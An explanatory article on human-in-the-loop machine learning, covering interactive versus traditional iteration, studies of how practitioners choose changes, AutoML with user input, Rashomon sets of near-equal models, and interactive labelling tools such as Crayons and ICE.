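# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how practitioners develop, release and oversee models through repeated changes

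## How people build and steer a learning system

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people take part at chosen points in building and running a machine-learning system. They label examples, pick settings, correct outputs or approve decisions. Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. To sort a company's support emails by rule, a programmer would have to list every phrase that signals a billing complaint. With machine learning, the programmer collects emails that staff have already sorted, and an algorithm finds which words go with which folder. The first result is rarely good enough, so people change something, run the system again and check the results. Each such round is called an *iteration*.

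The people involved fall into three groups, which can overlap. A *practitioner* builds or maintains learning systems as a job. A *domain expert* knows the subject but doesn't need to know machine learning; for the emails, this might be the head of support, who can recognise a refund request worded as a technical complaint. An *end user* works with the finished product, like the support agent who opens the sorted inbox.

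### The parts of a learning system

Suppose the company has 10,000 old emails, each filed by hand under billing, technical fault or cancellation. The *model* is the mathematical function that takes in an email and gives out a folder. A simple one stores a weight for every pairing of a word with a folder. For a new email it computes

score(folder) = sum over all words of (weight of the word for that folder × number of times the word occurs)

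and picks the folder with the highest score. *Training* is the procedure that sets the weights. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values, sorts some emails, compares its answers with the staff's, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times.

*Features* are the properties of an email that the model receives. Here they are word counts, but a practitioner could add the customer's subscription plan or the hour of arrival. If two emails have identical features, the model cannot tell them apart, even if a reader easily could. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training and training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each shift. Someone also has to choose the *objective*, which defines what counts as an error and how serious each error is. For example, losing a cancellation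 request for a week may be worse than misfiling ten billing questions.

To find out whether the model works, the practitioner tests it on *held-out data*, perhaps 2,000 of the emails that were kept out of training. A model that had merely memorised the other 8,000 emails would score perfectly on them but fail on new ones.

The *model space* is the set of all models that could result from the available choices of data, features, algorithm, settings and objective. Even with the data and objective fixed, three sets of features, four algorithms and ten settings for each algorithm give 120 possible models. Practitioners train only some of these, moving from one model to another with each iteration. Their progress depends a good deal on who chooses the next model and how soon that person sees the results.

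### Long rounds and short ones

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts two ways of exploring the space of possible models. In the traditional workflow, domain experts provide data or someone collects it, and practitioners work with the experts to choose features. The practitioners then try out algorithms, tune parameters, adjust the features and sometimes get more data, all to improve the model's score. They examine the results with the experts only after this work, and together they decide what to try next. Experts and end users can supply data, answer questions and comment on a model, but their comments affect it only through a practitioner. Amershi and colleagues call these iterations lengthy and asynchronous, because the model changes some time after people give feedback. Practitioners usually change several things in each round, and the new model can differ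 drastically from the old one.

In the email project, the head of support might complain on Monday that the model keeps labelling refund requests as technical faults. The engineer spends the week adding a feature, relabelling 300 emails and raising the learning rate, and delivers a new model the following Monday. It sends refund requests to billing, but it has also started sending some cancellations there. To find out which of the three changes caused the new error, the engineer has to undo them one at a time and retrain the model.

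Under the 2014 definition, interactive machine learning uses updates that are rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately in response to a person's input (rapid), only a particular aspect of it changes (focused), and the change is small enough that no single input transforms the model (incremental). For example, when the head of support drags a misfiled refund request into the billing folder, the weights linking "refund" and "charged" to that folder go up at once and the inbox re-sorts. She sees a dozen similar emails move correctly and one move wrongly, and she corrects that one. She can connect the effect with its cause because she has only just acted, and a bad correction does little harm because each update is small. This is why Amershi and colleagues think that people with little or no machine-learning expertise can steer such a system through quick, low-risk trial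 and error.

Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe interactive machine learning as a tight loop of "set-and-check". They add that a practitioner could get the same final behaviour by taking all the corrections a person made in a session and training an ordinary model on them in one batch. But without the session there might be no corrections to collect, since people make them in reaction to what they see the model getting wrong. On this view, the interactive method is more useful when people cannot state exactly what they want beforehand, or when no labels exist yet, than when a company already has 10,000 well-filed emails to train on.

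The first figure in *Power to the People* compares traditional and interactive machine learning. In the traditional workflow, development and use are separate phases. During development, the user gives data and insight to an expert, who gives the learning system data and design parameters, such as features, a choice of algorithm and thresholds, and gets back accuracy measures and visualisations. During use, the user receives predictions, recommendations or clusters. In the interactive workflow, development and use happen at the same time, without the expert as intermediary. The user gives the system labels, corrections, preferences and even choices of algorithm, and receives predictions, accuracy measures and questions. Accompanying plots show the model changing over time through large, widely spaced updates in the traditional workflow and small, frequent ones in the interactive workflow.

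One advantage of separating training from use is that the model stays fixed between the two phases, so someone can test it on held-out data before anyone relies on it. A model that changes with every correction has no such pause unless its designers build one in.

### The protein meetings

Amershi and colleagues illustrate the slow workflow with a taxonomy of proteins. Practitioners worked with biochemists to sort protein structures into families by *clustering*, which groups items by similarity without using labels. The practitioners computed a clustering and showed it to the biochemists at a meeting. The biochemists said that some proteins belonged together, others should be separated, and one cluster was too small. After the meeting, the practitioners treated these criticisms as constraints, carefully adjusted the clustering parameters to respect them, and recomputed the clustering. Both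 groups then had to wait for the next meeting to discuss the new result.

The story comes from the project lead's recollection in a 2013 workshop talk and does not include the number of meetings or the length of the waits. The effect of the waits therefore has to be inferred from how the process worked. There could be at most one round per meeting. All the comments in a meeting concerned the same clustering, although fixing the first complaint might have removed the third or created a worse problem elsewhere. Between meetings, the practitioners had no good way to check their own progress. *Meta Clustering* (Caruana, Elhawary and colleagues, 2006), which presents research that grew out of this work, explains that supervised learning has clear measures such as accuracy, whereas the quality of a clustering depends on what people intend to do with it. For the proteins, only the biochemists could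 judge that quality.

The slow rounds frustrated the practitioners, and Amershi and colleagues recount that Caruana, working with different co-authors, went on to develop algorithms that let a person try many clusterings in one sitting. Cohn, Caruana and McCallum based the system in *Semi-supervised Clustering with User Feedback* on the observation that criticising a grouping is easier than constructing one. The system clusters a set of documents and lets a person browse some of the clusters and object to whatever looks most out of place. The person can say that a document does not belong in its cluster, or that two documents should or should not be together. The system measures the distance between two documents as a weighted sum of how differently they use each word, with an adjustable weight for each word. When a person says that two documents belong in different clusters, the algorithm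 changes the weights in small steps to push the two apart, then clusters all the documents again. The person does not have to state the criterion for grouping or even know what it is.

Cohn and colleagues tested this on 125 Reuters news stories, 25 from each of five topics. A program simulated the user. After each clustering, it found two stories from different topics in the same cluster and required the algorithm to separate them. The researchers measured purity, the share of stories that would be correctly classified if each were assigned its cluster's majority topic. Purity levelled off after about ten constraints, while supervised learners needed three to six times as many labelled examples to reach the same level. After roughly 20 constraints, purity began to fall. Cohn and colleagues suspected that this was because Reuters had filed some stories under two topics at once, and the algorithm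 distorted its weights trying to separate stories that could not be separated.

A preliminary run on 20,000 newsgroup articles is more relevant to the biochemists' problem. The articles were about real cars, real aircraft, car simulators and flight simulators. A person could reasonably divide them by type of vehicle or by whether the vehicle was real or simulated, so the data alone did not determine the right answer. With ten constraints, the system reached about 80% accuracy on whichever division the feedback was based on. The same constraints gave 64% without the adjustable distance, and clustering with no feedback gave about 50%.

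These results somewhat overstate the method's performance. The simulated user in the Reuters test knew the correct topics and never got tired or changed its mind, and Cohn and colleagues say that comparing constraints with labels is comparing apples and oranges. Still, the Reuters procedure added one constraint per clustering, and ten such rounds can fit into a single sitting at a screen, whereas they would have taken ten meetings on the biochemists' schedule.

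*Meta Clustering* has the same goal, but the person chooses a clustering instead of correcting one. The program generates many reasonable clusterings, groups similar ones together, and shows the person a few that are qualitatively different. The National Science Foundation, which funded the project at Cornell University from 2004, described the aim as sparing people from engineering distance measures by hand.

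Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that must update at once often has to use a quicker, less accurate method, although more iterations can make up for some of the loss. Speed per update is also a poor guide to overall speed. In a review of image-correction tools, *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) cites timings for ten users of Crayons, an early interactive program for training image classifiers. They reached 97.5% agreement with a reference in three to four minutes using the algorithm that generalised better, but took over ten minutes with the one that fitted faster. The original study reported no statistical tests, but the gap is wide.

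### Who controls the learning

Writers use the terms "interactive", "active" and "human-in-the-loop" machine learning loosely. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, combine all three when they define their subject as an "active machine learning technique" that keeps a human in the loop. Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, distinguish the terms by who controls the learning process.

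In *active learning*, the system has control. It picks the 50 emails about which the model is least certain and asks the head of support to file them, in the hope that a few well-chosen labels will improve the model as much as many random ones would. In *machine teaching*, the domain expert has control. She decides what the model should see and in what order, perhaps starting with plain cancellations before she introduces customers who only threaten to leave. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes this field as an effort to make the teachers more effective, using programming habits such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping track of versions. *Interactive machine learning* lies between these two. The model produces an output, the person reacts to it, and the model changes, so control passes back and forth.

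The best arrangement depends on how wrong the model is at the start. Cohn and colleagues argue that if the system's default notion of similarity is far from the person's, an active learner will waste many questions, and a person browsing the data will find an informative example with less work. Real tools mix the arrangements. In the image-correction programs that Sporring reviews, the system may propose which part of an image to look at while the person decides where to mark it. Sporring therefore prefers to classify each choice by who makes it, rather than classify the application as a whole.

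A note in the 2014 paper further limits its scope to systems in which a person consciously interacts with the learner in order to improve it. This excludes a website that rearranges itself according to a visitor's clicks without the visitor's knowledge. In a film recommender, pressing "dislike" therefore counts, but scrolling past a film does not. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of outputs help to train language models. This method fits the 2014 definition poorly when the people judging never see the model change in response.

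Giving control to an expert helps only if the expert can supply what the model lacks. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues had a pathologist review 19 breast-tissue images that a model had divided into tissue types, and his corrections helped them build a better model for that task. He also pointed out the areas that a second model should focus on when classifying tumours by genetic subtype, but this guidance did not improve the results. The researchers conclude that some problems are hard for experts too.

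### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

So far, the person in the loop has shaped the model. "Human in the loop" also has a second common meaning: a person who approves the system's individual decisions. Suppose the email system starts drafting replies, and an agent reads each one before it goes out. The agent can stop a bad reply, but rejecting it doesn't change the model, which will produce similar drafts unless someone feeds her rejections back into training. The head of support's corrections, by contrast, affect every later email, but she may never see a reply before a customer does. A company can have either person without the other, so lawmakers who require human oversight need to specify which they mean.

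Sporring distinguishes corrections that repair the current output from corrections that improve a model for later use, so even seeing a person make a correction does not show which role they are playing. With some image tools, a person can click until the outline on the screen is right without changing the underlying model. One image tool does adjust the model's parameters, but only for the image being corrected. In another project, a physician corrected heart outlines on 933 patients' scans while the model trained on those corrections, so the corrections served both purposes.

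Natarajan and colleagues also distinguish systems by whether the machine or the person makes the decision. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems where the machine decides and people guide or correct it, as when viewers flag unsuitable videos to a recommender. When a physician prescribes a steroid and a program warns that the patient has diabetes, the physician decides, and they call this "AI in the loop". They class machine teaching among the systems in which the machine is in charge, whereas Vázquez-Lema and colleagues put the human in control. The two views are compatible, because Natarajan and colleagues consider who decides once the system is running, while Vázquez-Lema and colleagues consider who directs what it learns.

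Natarajan and colleagues' category of machine-led systems still includes both kinds of human work. In their table of examples, a logistics manager corrects a cost-forecasting model's past mistakes and gives it advice, while bank staff confirm the transactions that a fraud detector has flagged. They note that developers usually evaluate such systems by accuracy and related scores. They consider these scores insufficient for the program that assists physicians, because a physician may ignore a correct warning, and the important question is whether patients do better when their physicians have the program.

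## Choosing what to change next

Suppose the email-sorting model files 80% of held-out emails correctly and the company wants 90%. The engineer can change the data, the features, the model class, the hyperparameters or the objective. A *model class* is a family of models with the same form, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The engineer can usually get some idea of where to start by looking at the model's mistakes.

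Suppose a model that sorts customer emails into folders misses most cancellations, and only 200 of its 8,000 training emails are cancellations. More examples of cancellations will probably help more than a new algorithm. If staff have been filing the same complaint in different folders, relabelling might help more. But extra emails won't help if the model lacks the information it needs. When a customer writes only "it happened again", nobody could file the message without knowing what happened the first time, so the engineer needs to add a feature that records the customer's previous complaint.

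A new model class makes sense when the features hold the right information but the model can't combine it. The word-count model adds a separate weight for each word, so "not" shifts the score by the same amount whether the email also contains "cancel" or "working". A decision tree can test for both words together. Changing hyperparameters takes the least human work, because nobody has to label an email or write new code, and a computer can try different values overnight.

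Changing the objective is the right choice when the model does well on a measure that doesn't match what the company wants. If the engineer makes lost cancellations count for more, overall accuracy might fall while the company is better off. But the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the engineer has to rescore the earlier models.

### Why nobody tries everything

Suppose the engineer narrows the problem to six choices: the set of training emails, the features, the model class, the learning rate, the batch size (how many emails the algorithm processes between weight updates) and the objective. With five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. If each takes four hours to train on one GPU, the type of chip usually used for this work, trying them all takes 62,500 GPU-hours, which is over seven years on one GPU or 26 days on a hundred.

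A cheaper plan starts from a baseline and changes one choice at a time. Each of the six choices has four alternatives, so the plan needs 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 runs and 100 GPU-hours, a little over four days on one GPU. However, it misses *interactions*, where the effect of one change depends on another. These invented accuracies show how that happens:

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 80% | 78% |
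| High learning rate | 77% | 85% |

Starting from the low learning rate and small batch, the engineer would try each change alone, see accuracy drop both times, and reject both, so she would never find the 85% model. Testing every pair of changes as well would add 240 runs, for a total of 1,060 GPU-hours, and would still miss improvements that require three changes at once.

Interactions are common in machine learning. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about the maintenance costs of learning systems, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call the problem the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training fits all the weights together, so they depend on one another. If the engineer adds a feature for whether the customer paid a bill in the past week, training may shift weight from "refund" and "charged" to the new feature. The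 new model could then misfile refund requests from customers who paid a month ago, which the old model filed correctly. Sculley and colleagues describe the same effect when someone removes a feature or when the values of an existing one start to follow a different pattern. They extend the principle to hyperparameters, the selection of data, the rule for when to stop training, and practically every other adjustment.

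Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on which folder each of nine emails belongs in, and each model misfiles a different three. Every email still gets two correct votes, so the group makes no mistakes. An engineer then improves the first model so that it misfiles only two emails, but the second model also gets those two wrong. If both models pick the same wrong folder, they outvote the third, and the group now makes two mistakes. A system can also get worse when one team corrects a faulty input that another team's model has learned to compensate for.

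Sculley and colleagues argue from experience with production systems and don't measure how large these effects usually are. The principle is therefore a reason to check the whole system after each change, but it doesn't prove that changing one thing at a time usually fails. In their examples of messy configurations, one feature has wrong values for four days in September, and another is so slow to compute that the system can't also use a third. Problems like these would make some of the 15,625 configurations impossible to run and cause others to produce misleading results.

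### Reconstructing the rounds from published papers

Teams rarely publish a record of everything they tried. In *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows*, Xin, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to reconstruct the development process from 105 applied machine-learning papers published in 2016. Forty-five came from the applied track of KDD, a data-mining conference, and 20 each came from a language-processing conference, a computer-vision conference and the journal *Nature Biotechnology*. Three graduate students independently read every paper, and an operation or metric counted only if at least two of them found it.

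From these counts, Xin and colleagues estimated the number of iterations of three kinds:

data-preparation iterations = D

learning iterations = (M − 1) + (P − 1)

evaluation iterations = min(E, T + F)

D is the number of different data-preparation operations in the paper, such as joining two sources or defining a feature. M is the number of model classes, and P is the number of different hyperparameters the researchers tuned. E is the number of evaluation methods, and T and F are the numbers of tables and figures with results. The second formula subtracts one from each count because the first version of the system must have a model and some hyperparameters. The third takes the smaller number on the assumption that an evaluation iteration produces either all the results for one metric or one whole table or figure.

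In an invented paper about sorting support emails, the researchers join the emails to a customer database, rescale the word counts and define a feature for previous complaints, so D = 3. They compare three model classes and tune the learning rate and the batch size, which gives (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 3 learning iterations. They report four evaluation methods in one table and one figure, which gives min(4, 2) = 2 evaluation iterations. The estimated total is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 iterations.

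The researchers might have done far more work than that. If they tried ten learning rates with ten batch sizes for each of the three model classes, they trained 300 models, but the formula still gives three learning iterations because it counts hyperparameters, not their values. A paper with one model class and one tuned hyperparameter gets zero. Xin and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it assumes that researchers tried each variant exactly once. They also assume one change per iteration, reasoning that several changes at once would hide the contribution of each. But Amershi and colleagues describe practitioners as usually changing several things per round. If so, the formulas may overcount some iterations and miss others.

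Evaluation was the most common kind of iteration in all five fields, and data preparation was more common than learning in every field except computer vision. The social and natural sciences had the largest share of data-preparation iterations, which Xin and colleagues attribute to smaller datasets, reliance on expert knowledge and a preference for explainable models. Papers on language and vision had fewer data-preparation iterations and more learning iterations. Many used deep neural networks, which learn their own features, and they drew on a small number of datasets that other researchers had already cleaned. Even so, about a third of all the papers used features designed by hand from knowledge of the subject.

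The comparison between fields is more useful than the counts. Publications leave out most failed attempts and present results side by side, so a reader can't tell what the researchers tried first. By convention, they also give more space to models than to data preparation, so it is more striking that data preparation leads in four fields. The large number of evaluation iterations may partly reflect what reviewers expect in a results section. Each field also had few papers, all from 2016, before large language models became a common starting point for work on text.

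### What practitioners say they change

Interviews can reveal the abandoned attempts that publications omit. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, each responsible for a model in regular use. They recruited the engineers during the 2021–2022 academic year, first through their professional contacts and then by advertising online to reach smaller companies and other industries. Six engineers each came from small, medium and large companies, and all but two worked in the United States. Each video interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The researchers labelled transcript passages by topic and grouped the topics into themes. By the sixteenth interview, they had stopped finding major new themes.

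Nine of the engineers recommended giving the model more information, usually through new features, rather than changing the model. A manager at a bank said he starts with a fixed model because it makes iterations faster, and that most of the improvement then comes from the data. An engineer at a website-building company said some of the company's models had been around for six or seven years. Shankar and colleagues note that older research found changes to the model more fruitful, and suggest that modelling software may have been less mature then.

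This preference may partly reflect the engineers' jobs, since many had inherited a working model. They were also describing their own habits, so the interviews don't show what would have happened if they had spent the same effort on the model. For someone starting without a model, the choice of model class could matter much more.

Seven engineers said they kept code changes as small as possible, because small changes are faster to review and easier to test and combine with other people's work. In large organisations, they usually edited a separate settings file instead of the main program. Small changes make it easier to find which line caused a difference, but they don't remove the interactions that Sculley and colleagues describe, since a one-line change to the learning rate can alter every weight. For bigger changes, some engineers copied the whole code base and edited the copy, which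 was quick but left them with diverging versions. One engineer at a cloud-computing company had come to think that model developers skip good software practice because it conflicts with fast exploration, not because they are lazy.

Many ideas for experiments came from colleagues who had already explored the data. Two engineers recalled successful projects that began as conversations on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of them said he looks to data scientists for features that correlate with what he wants to predict. Another engineer said she fixed small problems for other teams mainly so that she could ask them for help later. A practitioner who works alone may therefore miss a good experiment because the person who knows about it is on another team.

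The engineers disagreed somewhat about how many experiments to run. A manager working on autonomous vehicles said the rate of experimentation was his most important performance measure. A manager in advertising objected to "keeping GPUs warm", or launching experiments mainly because machines were available, because he thought people who do this stop asking which experiment would be most valuable. Both can be right if speed means learning from one result before choosing the next experiment. An engineer working on recommender systems had switched from running many ideas in parallel to spending a week on each, and said this made him much more productive. Parallel runs still suit ideas that don't depend on each other, such as different hyperparameter values, but several engineers found it hard to keep track of many experiments at once.

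Constant experimentation also means that a successful project can leave most of its models unused. A team that tries fifty versions and releases only the best one leaves 98% of them unused. Shankar and colleagues describe as misguided the popular statistic that 90% of machine-learning models never reach users.

### Changing the data

Hohman, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Visualizing Data Iteration in Machine Learning*, found a similar preference for data among 23 practitioners in 13 teams at Apple. One developer said that his team usually improved performance more by adding or cleaning data than by changing the model's code. Another team received about 5% more labelled data every month, which could significantly affect the model's performance. Several practitioners worked on computer vision, the one field in which Xin and colleagues found more iterations on learning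 than on data preparation. The findings probably differ because academic researchers often compare models on a shared, fixed dataset, while a product team can collect the images its model gets wrong.

Practitioners can add, remove or modify examples in a dataset. Hohman and colleagues found that teams most often added examples and rarely removed any. Some teams collected random new examples at regular intervals. Where labelling was expensive, they looked for specific examples that the dataset lacked, which would suit the email model's missing cancellations. Teams also created artificial examples, such as rotated photographs or computer-generated scenes under different lighting. If they could not get new raw data, they added more labels to the data they had.

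Datasets changed once a month in some projects and every minute in others, so a better score could come from new data or from a change to the model. To tell which, teams either froze the data while they tuned the model, or used the same code to train one version on the old data and another on the new, then tested both on the same examples. Frozen data goes out of date, but the practitioners had no settled rule for when to unfreeze it or when to stop paying for new labels.

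To help with these decisions, Hohman and colleagues built Chameleon, a program that compares versions of a dataset and the models trained on them. It groups examples by whether both models get them right, both get them wrong, or only the older or newer model gets them right. They tried it with a developer whose dataset had about 64,000 examples and 20 features from phone sensor readings. They trained the same model on each version of the data, keeping the code and the source of randomness fixed. The developer already knew that most values sat at one end of their range, but he was surprised by how extreme the pattern was and decided to analyse part of that range separately. He also found groups of users with little history in the data, for whom the model predicted poorly. These findings gave him specific options for his next change, although one session with one developer can't show whether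 the tool leads to better models.

### Letting an algorithm search

Hyperparameters are the easiest choice to automate because a program can change a number and compare the scores. *Grid search* takes a list of values for each setting and trains a model with every combination. This is thorough but takes a lot of computation, since the example with six choices needs all 15,625 runs.

*Random search* picks combinations at random and stops when the budget runs out. The chance that at least one of n random configurations is among the best 5% is

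1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 60 random runs, the chance of trying at least one of the best 5% of configurations is about 95%, and the runs take 240 GPU-hours instead of the 62,500 needed for the full grid. Random search also tries more values of each setting. With 25 runs and two numerical settings, a five-by-five grid tests only five values of each, while random search can test 25. This helps when one setting matters much more than the other. But the best 5% of configurations in this example includes 781 models, and most of them could still fall short of the accuracy the company wants.

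*Bayesian optimisation* uses the results so far to choose the next run. After a few runs, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule then picks the configuration with the highest *expected improvement*:

EI(x) = average of max(0, score(x) − best score so far)

The average is over the possible scores for configuration x under the statistical model. Suppose the best model so far has 86% accuracy. Configuration A has a predicted accuracy of 86% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and B has a predicted accuracy of 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.04 points for A and 0.76 for B. The algorithm tries B, even though its predicted score is lower, because B could score much higher. It then adds the result to its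 data and repeats. This usually takes fewer runs than random search, but it is harder to spread over many machines because each choice depends on earlier results.

*Automated machine learning*, or AutoML, extends the search beyond hyperparameters. *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (Barbudo, Ramírez and Romero, 2024) describes programs that choose which algorithms to use, their order and their settings. For the email project, such a program could decide whether to rescale the word counts before training and which model to use, such as a decision tree or a neural network. A person still has to supply the data, choose the objective and decide which options the program may consider. The program won't detect that staff filed 300 emails in the wrong folder, and if the objective treats all mistakes equally, it may select a model that loses cancellations. An AI agent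 that chooses experiments can search more flexibly, but it also needs a goal.

Barbudo and colleagues tested whether people can help during the search. Their program creates a population of candidate workflows, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over many generations. After 15 generations, it pauses to show the user its progress. The user can then rule out algorithms or settings, and the program replaces any workflows that used them. In an experiment with 20 participants, more than 75% improved accuracy, evaluation time or both, compared with running the program alone.

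That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 75% of participants would improve at least one of the two measures if each had an even chance of improving by luck, independently of the other. The search would also naturally get faster after someone removed slow algorithms. The tests with simulated users are more informative. In those tests, accuracy barely changed, while evaluation time fell noticeably on several datasets. So people can probably make the search faster without making its results worse, but the evidence that they make the models more accurate is weaker.

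Barbudo and colleagues let the user control which options remain in the search, while *Gaggle* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2020) lets people influence the goal of the search. Das and colleagues point out that AutoML tools optimise whatever someone can measure and often ignore feedback from the user. In their example, the head of a baseball camp sorts some of 400 players into groups such as "best" and "struggling" by dragging their names. Bayesian optimisation then searches more than 200 models for one that matches his choices. If he sees a player in the wrong group, he moves the name and starts another search, so he never has to express his idea of a good player as a formula. But the tool is designed for organising data the user already has, not for labelling new players. A company that wanted to sort next month's emails would need to test whether a model chosen this way still works on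 them.

Some people would rather state the goal directly. Das's (2021) dissertation, *Empowering Users to Communicate Their Preferences to Machine Learning Models*, presents one tool for building objectives interactively and another for finding conflicts between them. For example, the head of support might require that the model never miss a cancellation and never file an ordinary complaint as one, but perhaps no available model can do both.

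### Many models with almost the same score

Even a perfect search may not produce a single winner. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class that perform about as well as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of the same murder are all plausible, and the statistician Leo Breiman first applied it to predictive models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a threshold on the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. In symbols, a model f belongs to the set if

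loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in the class + ε

where ε is how much worse than the best model someone is willing to accept.

Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on credit records to predict whether borrowers would default. The models' accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, with margins of about two points. To see what each model relied on, they scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose. The table gives the results for three of the models.

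| Model | Accuracy | External risk score scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of credit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Logistic regression depends heavily on the share of available credit a borrower has used, while the additive model ignores it. The two models are almost equally accurate, but switching between them would change the reasons given to rejected applicants and might change who is rejected, so the lender can't choose on accuracy alone.

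This can happen when several features carry the same information. If nearly every old email that contains "refund" also contains "charged", one model can rely on the first word and another on the second, and they will score equally well until customers start writing differently. Rudin and colleagues emphasise another cause, randomness in the outcomes. When two borrowers have identical records and only one repays, no model can predict both correctly. This noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so it is harder to tell which model is best. Rudin and colleagues cite proofs, for specific cases, that noisier data tends to produce larger Rashomon sets.

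They also argue that a large set often contains a simple model. On the credit data, a decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy. They conclude from results like this that people often don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Their argument is mainly about noisy data in tables, such as credit or medical records, and doesn't necessarily apply to images or text.

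For some simple model classes, a program can find the whole Rashomon set. TreeFARMS, the algorithm in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), does this for small decision trees. Rudin and colleagues show a set of 1,365 trees it found for a dataset on reoffending among criminal defendants. Few people would read through that many trees, so *TimberTrek* (2022) presents them as a chart of concentric rings, in which each segment stands for a step in the trees' decision rules. Features that appear in many accurate trees take up more space, and a panel lets users search for trees with particular properties.

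When an expert objects to a model, the practitioner normally has to turn the objection into a constraint and train again, which is why the protein researchers had to wait for their next meeting. If the practitioner has already computed the whole set of accurate trees, the expert can rule out a variable and immediately see which trees don't use it. Rudin and colleagues report that computing the set takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. The practitioner should still test the chosen tree on fresh data, because when people choose among many models by their scores on the same examples, the one they choose may have scored well by luck.

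Finding the whole set is not feasible for larger models. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), the most common substitute is to train the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points and keep those that perform well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) did this with models that interpret traffic scenes, keeping every model with at least 95% of the best one's performance. All 100 of its boosted-tree models qualified, but only 32 of its 116 graph neural networks did. Repeated training gives people alternatives to choose from, but it can't rule out the existence of a better-suited model.

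The size of the set also depends on the tolerance. If a lender's best model has 72% accuracy, a 95% rule would admit a model with 68.4%, which makes 36 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Someone has to decide whether a clearer explanation or a fairer pattern of errors is worth the extra mistakes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends running several different algorithms and comparing their scores to get a rough idea of whether such a choice exists. Similar scores suggest a large set, but not every dataset has one. TreeFARMS found only one tree for a dataset of votes in the United States Congress.

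## Working with domain experts and users

An expert who can rule out a variable in a list of finished decision trees is helping to choose the model, but few projects can give her such a list. The head of support can quickly see that an email is in the wrong folder, but she usually can't tell whether the model needs a new feature or a lower learning rate. Researchers have therefore built tools that let experts change the model by pointing out mistakes or saying which ones do the most harm, for example. These tools vary widely in how much work they take and which errors they can fix.

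### Labelling where the model fails

The simplest tools need only labels, but they let people see the model's mistakes before deciding what to label. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen describe Crayons, the 2003 image-training program whose timings Sporring cites. They built it for designers who want to control software with a camera but know nothing about image processing. To make a hand tracker, the designer opens some photographs and paints a few pixels of skin in one colour and a few of background in another. The program trains a decision tree on the painted pixels and overlays its classification of the whole image on the photograph. Where the result is wrong, perhaps along the edges of the fingers, the designer paints again.

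Fails and Olsen wanted each training run to take at most three seconds on about 100,000 painted pixels with about 175 measurements each. A decision tree needs a threshold for each question, such as whether a pixel's redness is above 140, and checking every possible threshold took too long. Crayons therefore checks only the middle 20% of each measurement's values. Fails and Olsen accept that the tree learns less well this way, because faster training lets designers correct it more often and reach a good model sooner.

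After brief training, five people tried Crayons on four problems, each working until 98% of pixels matched a version the researchers had labelled by hand. On average, they took 5 minutes 20 seconds to pick out skin, two and a half minutes for paper cards on a table, about a minute for a robot car on a carpet, and 39 seconds for the spot of a laser pointer. Fails and Olsen say that programming such a classifier by hand could take days, weeks or months, but they didn't time anyone doing it. The 98% threshold is also a weak test for the laser spot, because it allows 1,536 wrong pixels in a 320-by-240 image and the spot probably covers far fewer. If so, a model that labelled the whole image as background would have passed.

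The researchers also noticed that people who painted a little and then checked the result finished sooner than people who painted many pixels between runs. The second group spent effort on pixels that the model might have classified correctly anyway.

Finding useful examples is harder when the category is rare. *ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) uses book reviews as an example. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review and a model needs about a thousand of them, people would have to label about ten million random pages. With ICE, a system built at Microsoft, one person starts by searching for a few book reviews. The model retrains within seconds as new labels arrive. The system selects more pages that might be reviews and fills in the model's predictions, so the person only has to change the wrong ones.

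The same person can add features, such as a list of the names of months. Simard and colleagues suggest a way to choose between adding features and adding labels. If the model misclassifies examples it was trained on, it may lack a feature that would separate them. If it fails mainly on test examples, it may need more labeled examples of that kind. This gives a domain expert a simple version of the diagnosis practitioners make when choosing their next change. Simard and colleagues say that people without machine-learning expertise can build a model with ICE in a few hours, but present only preliminary results.

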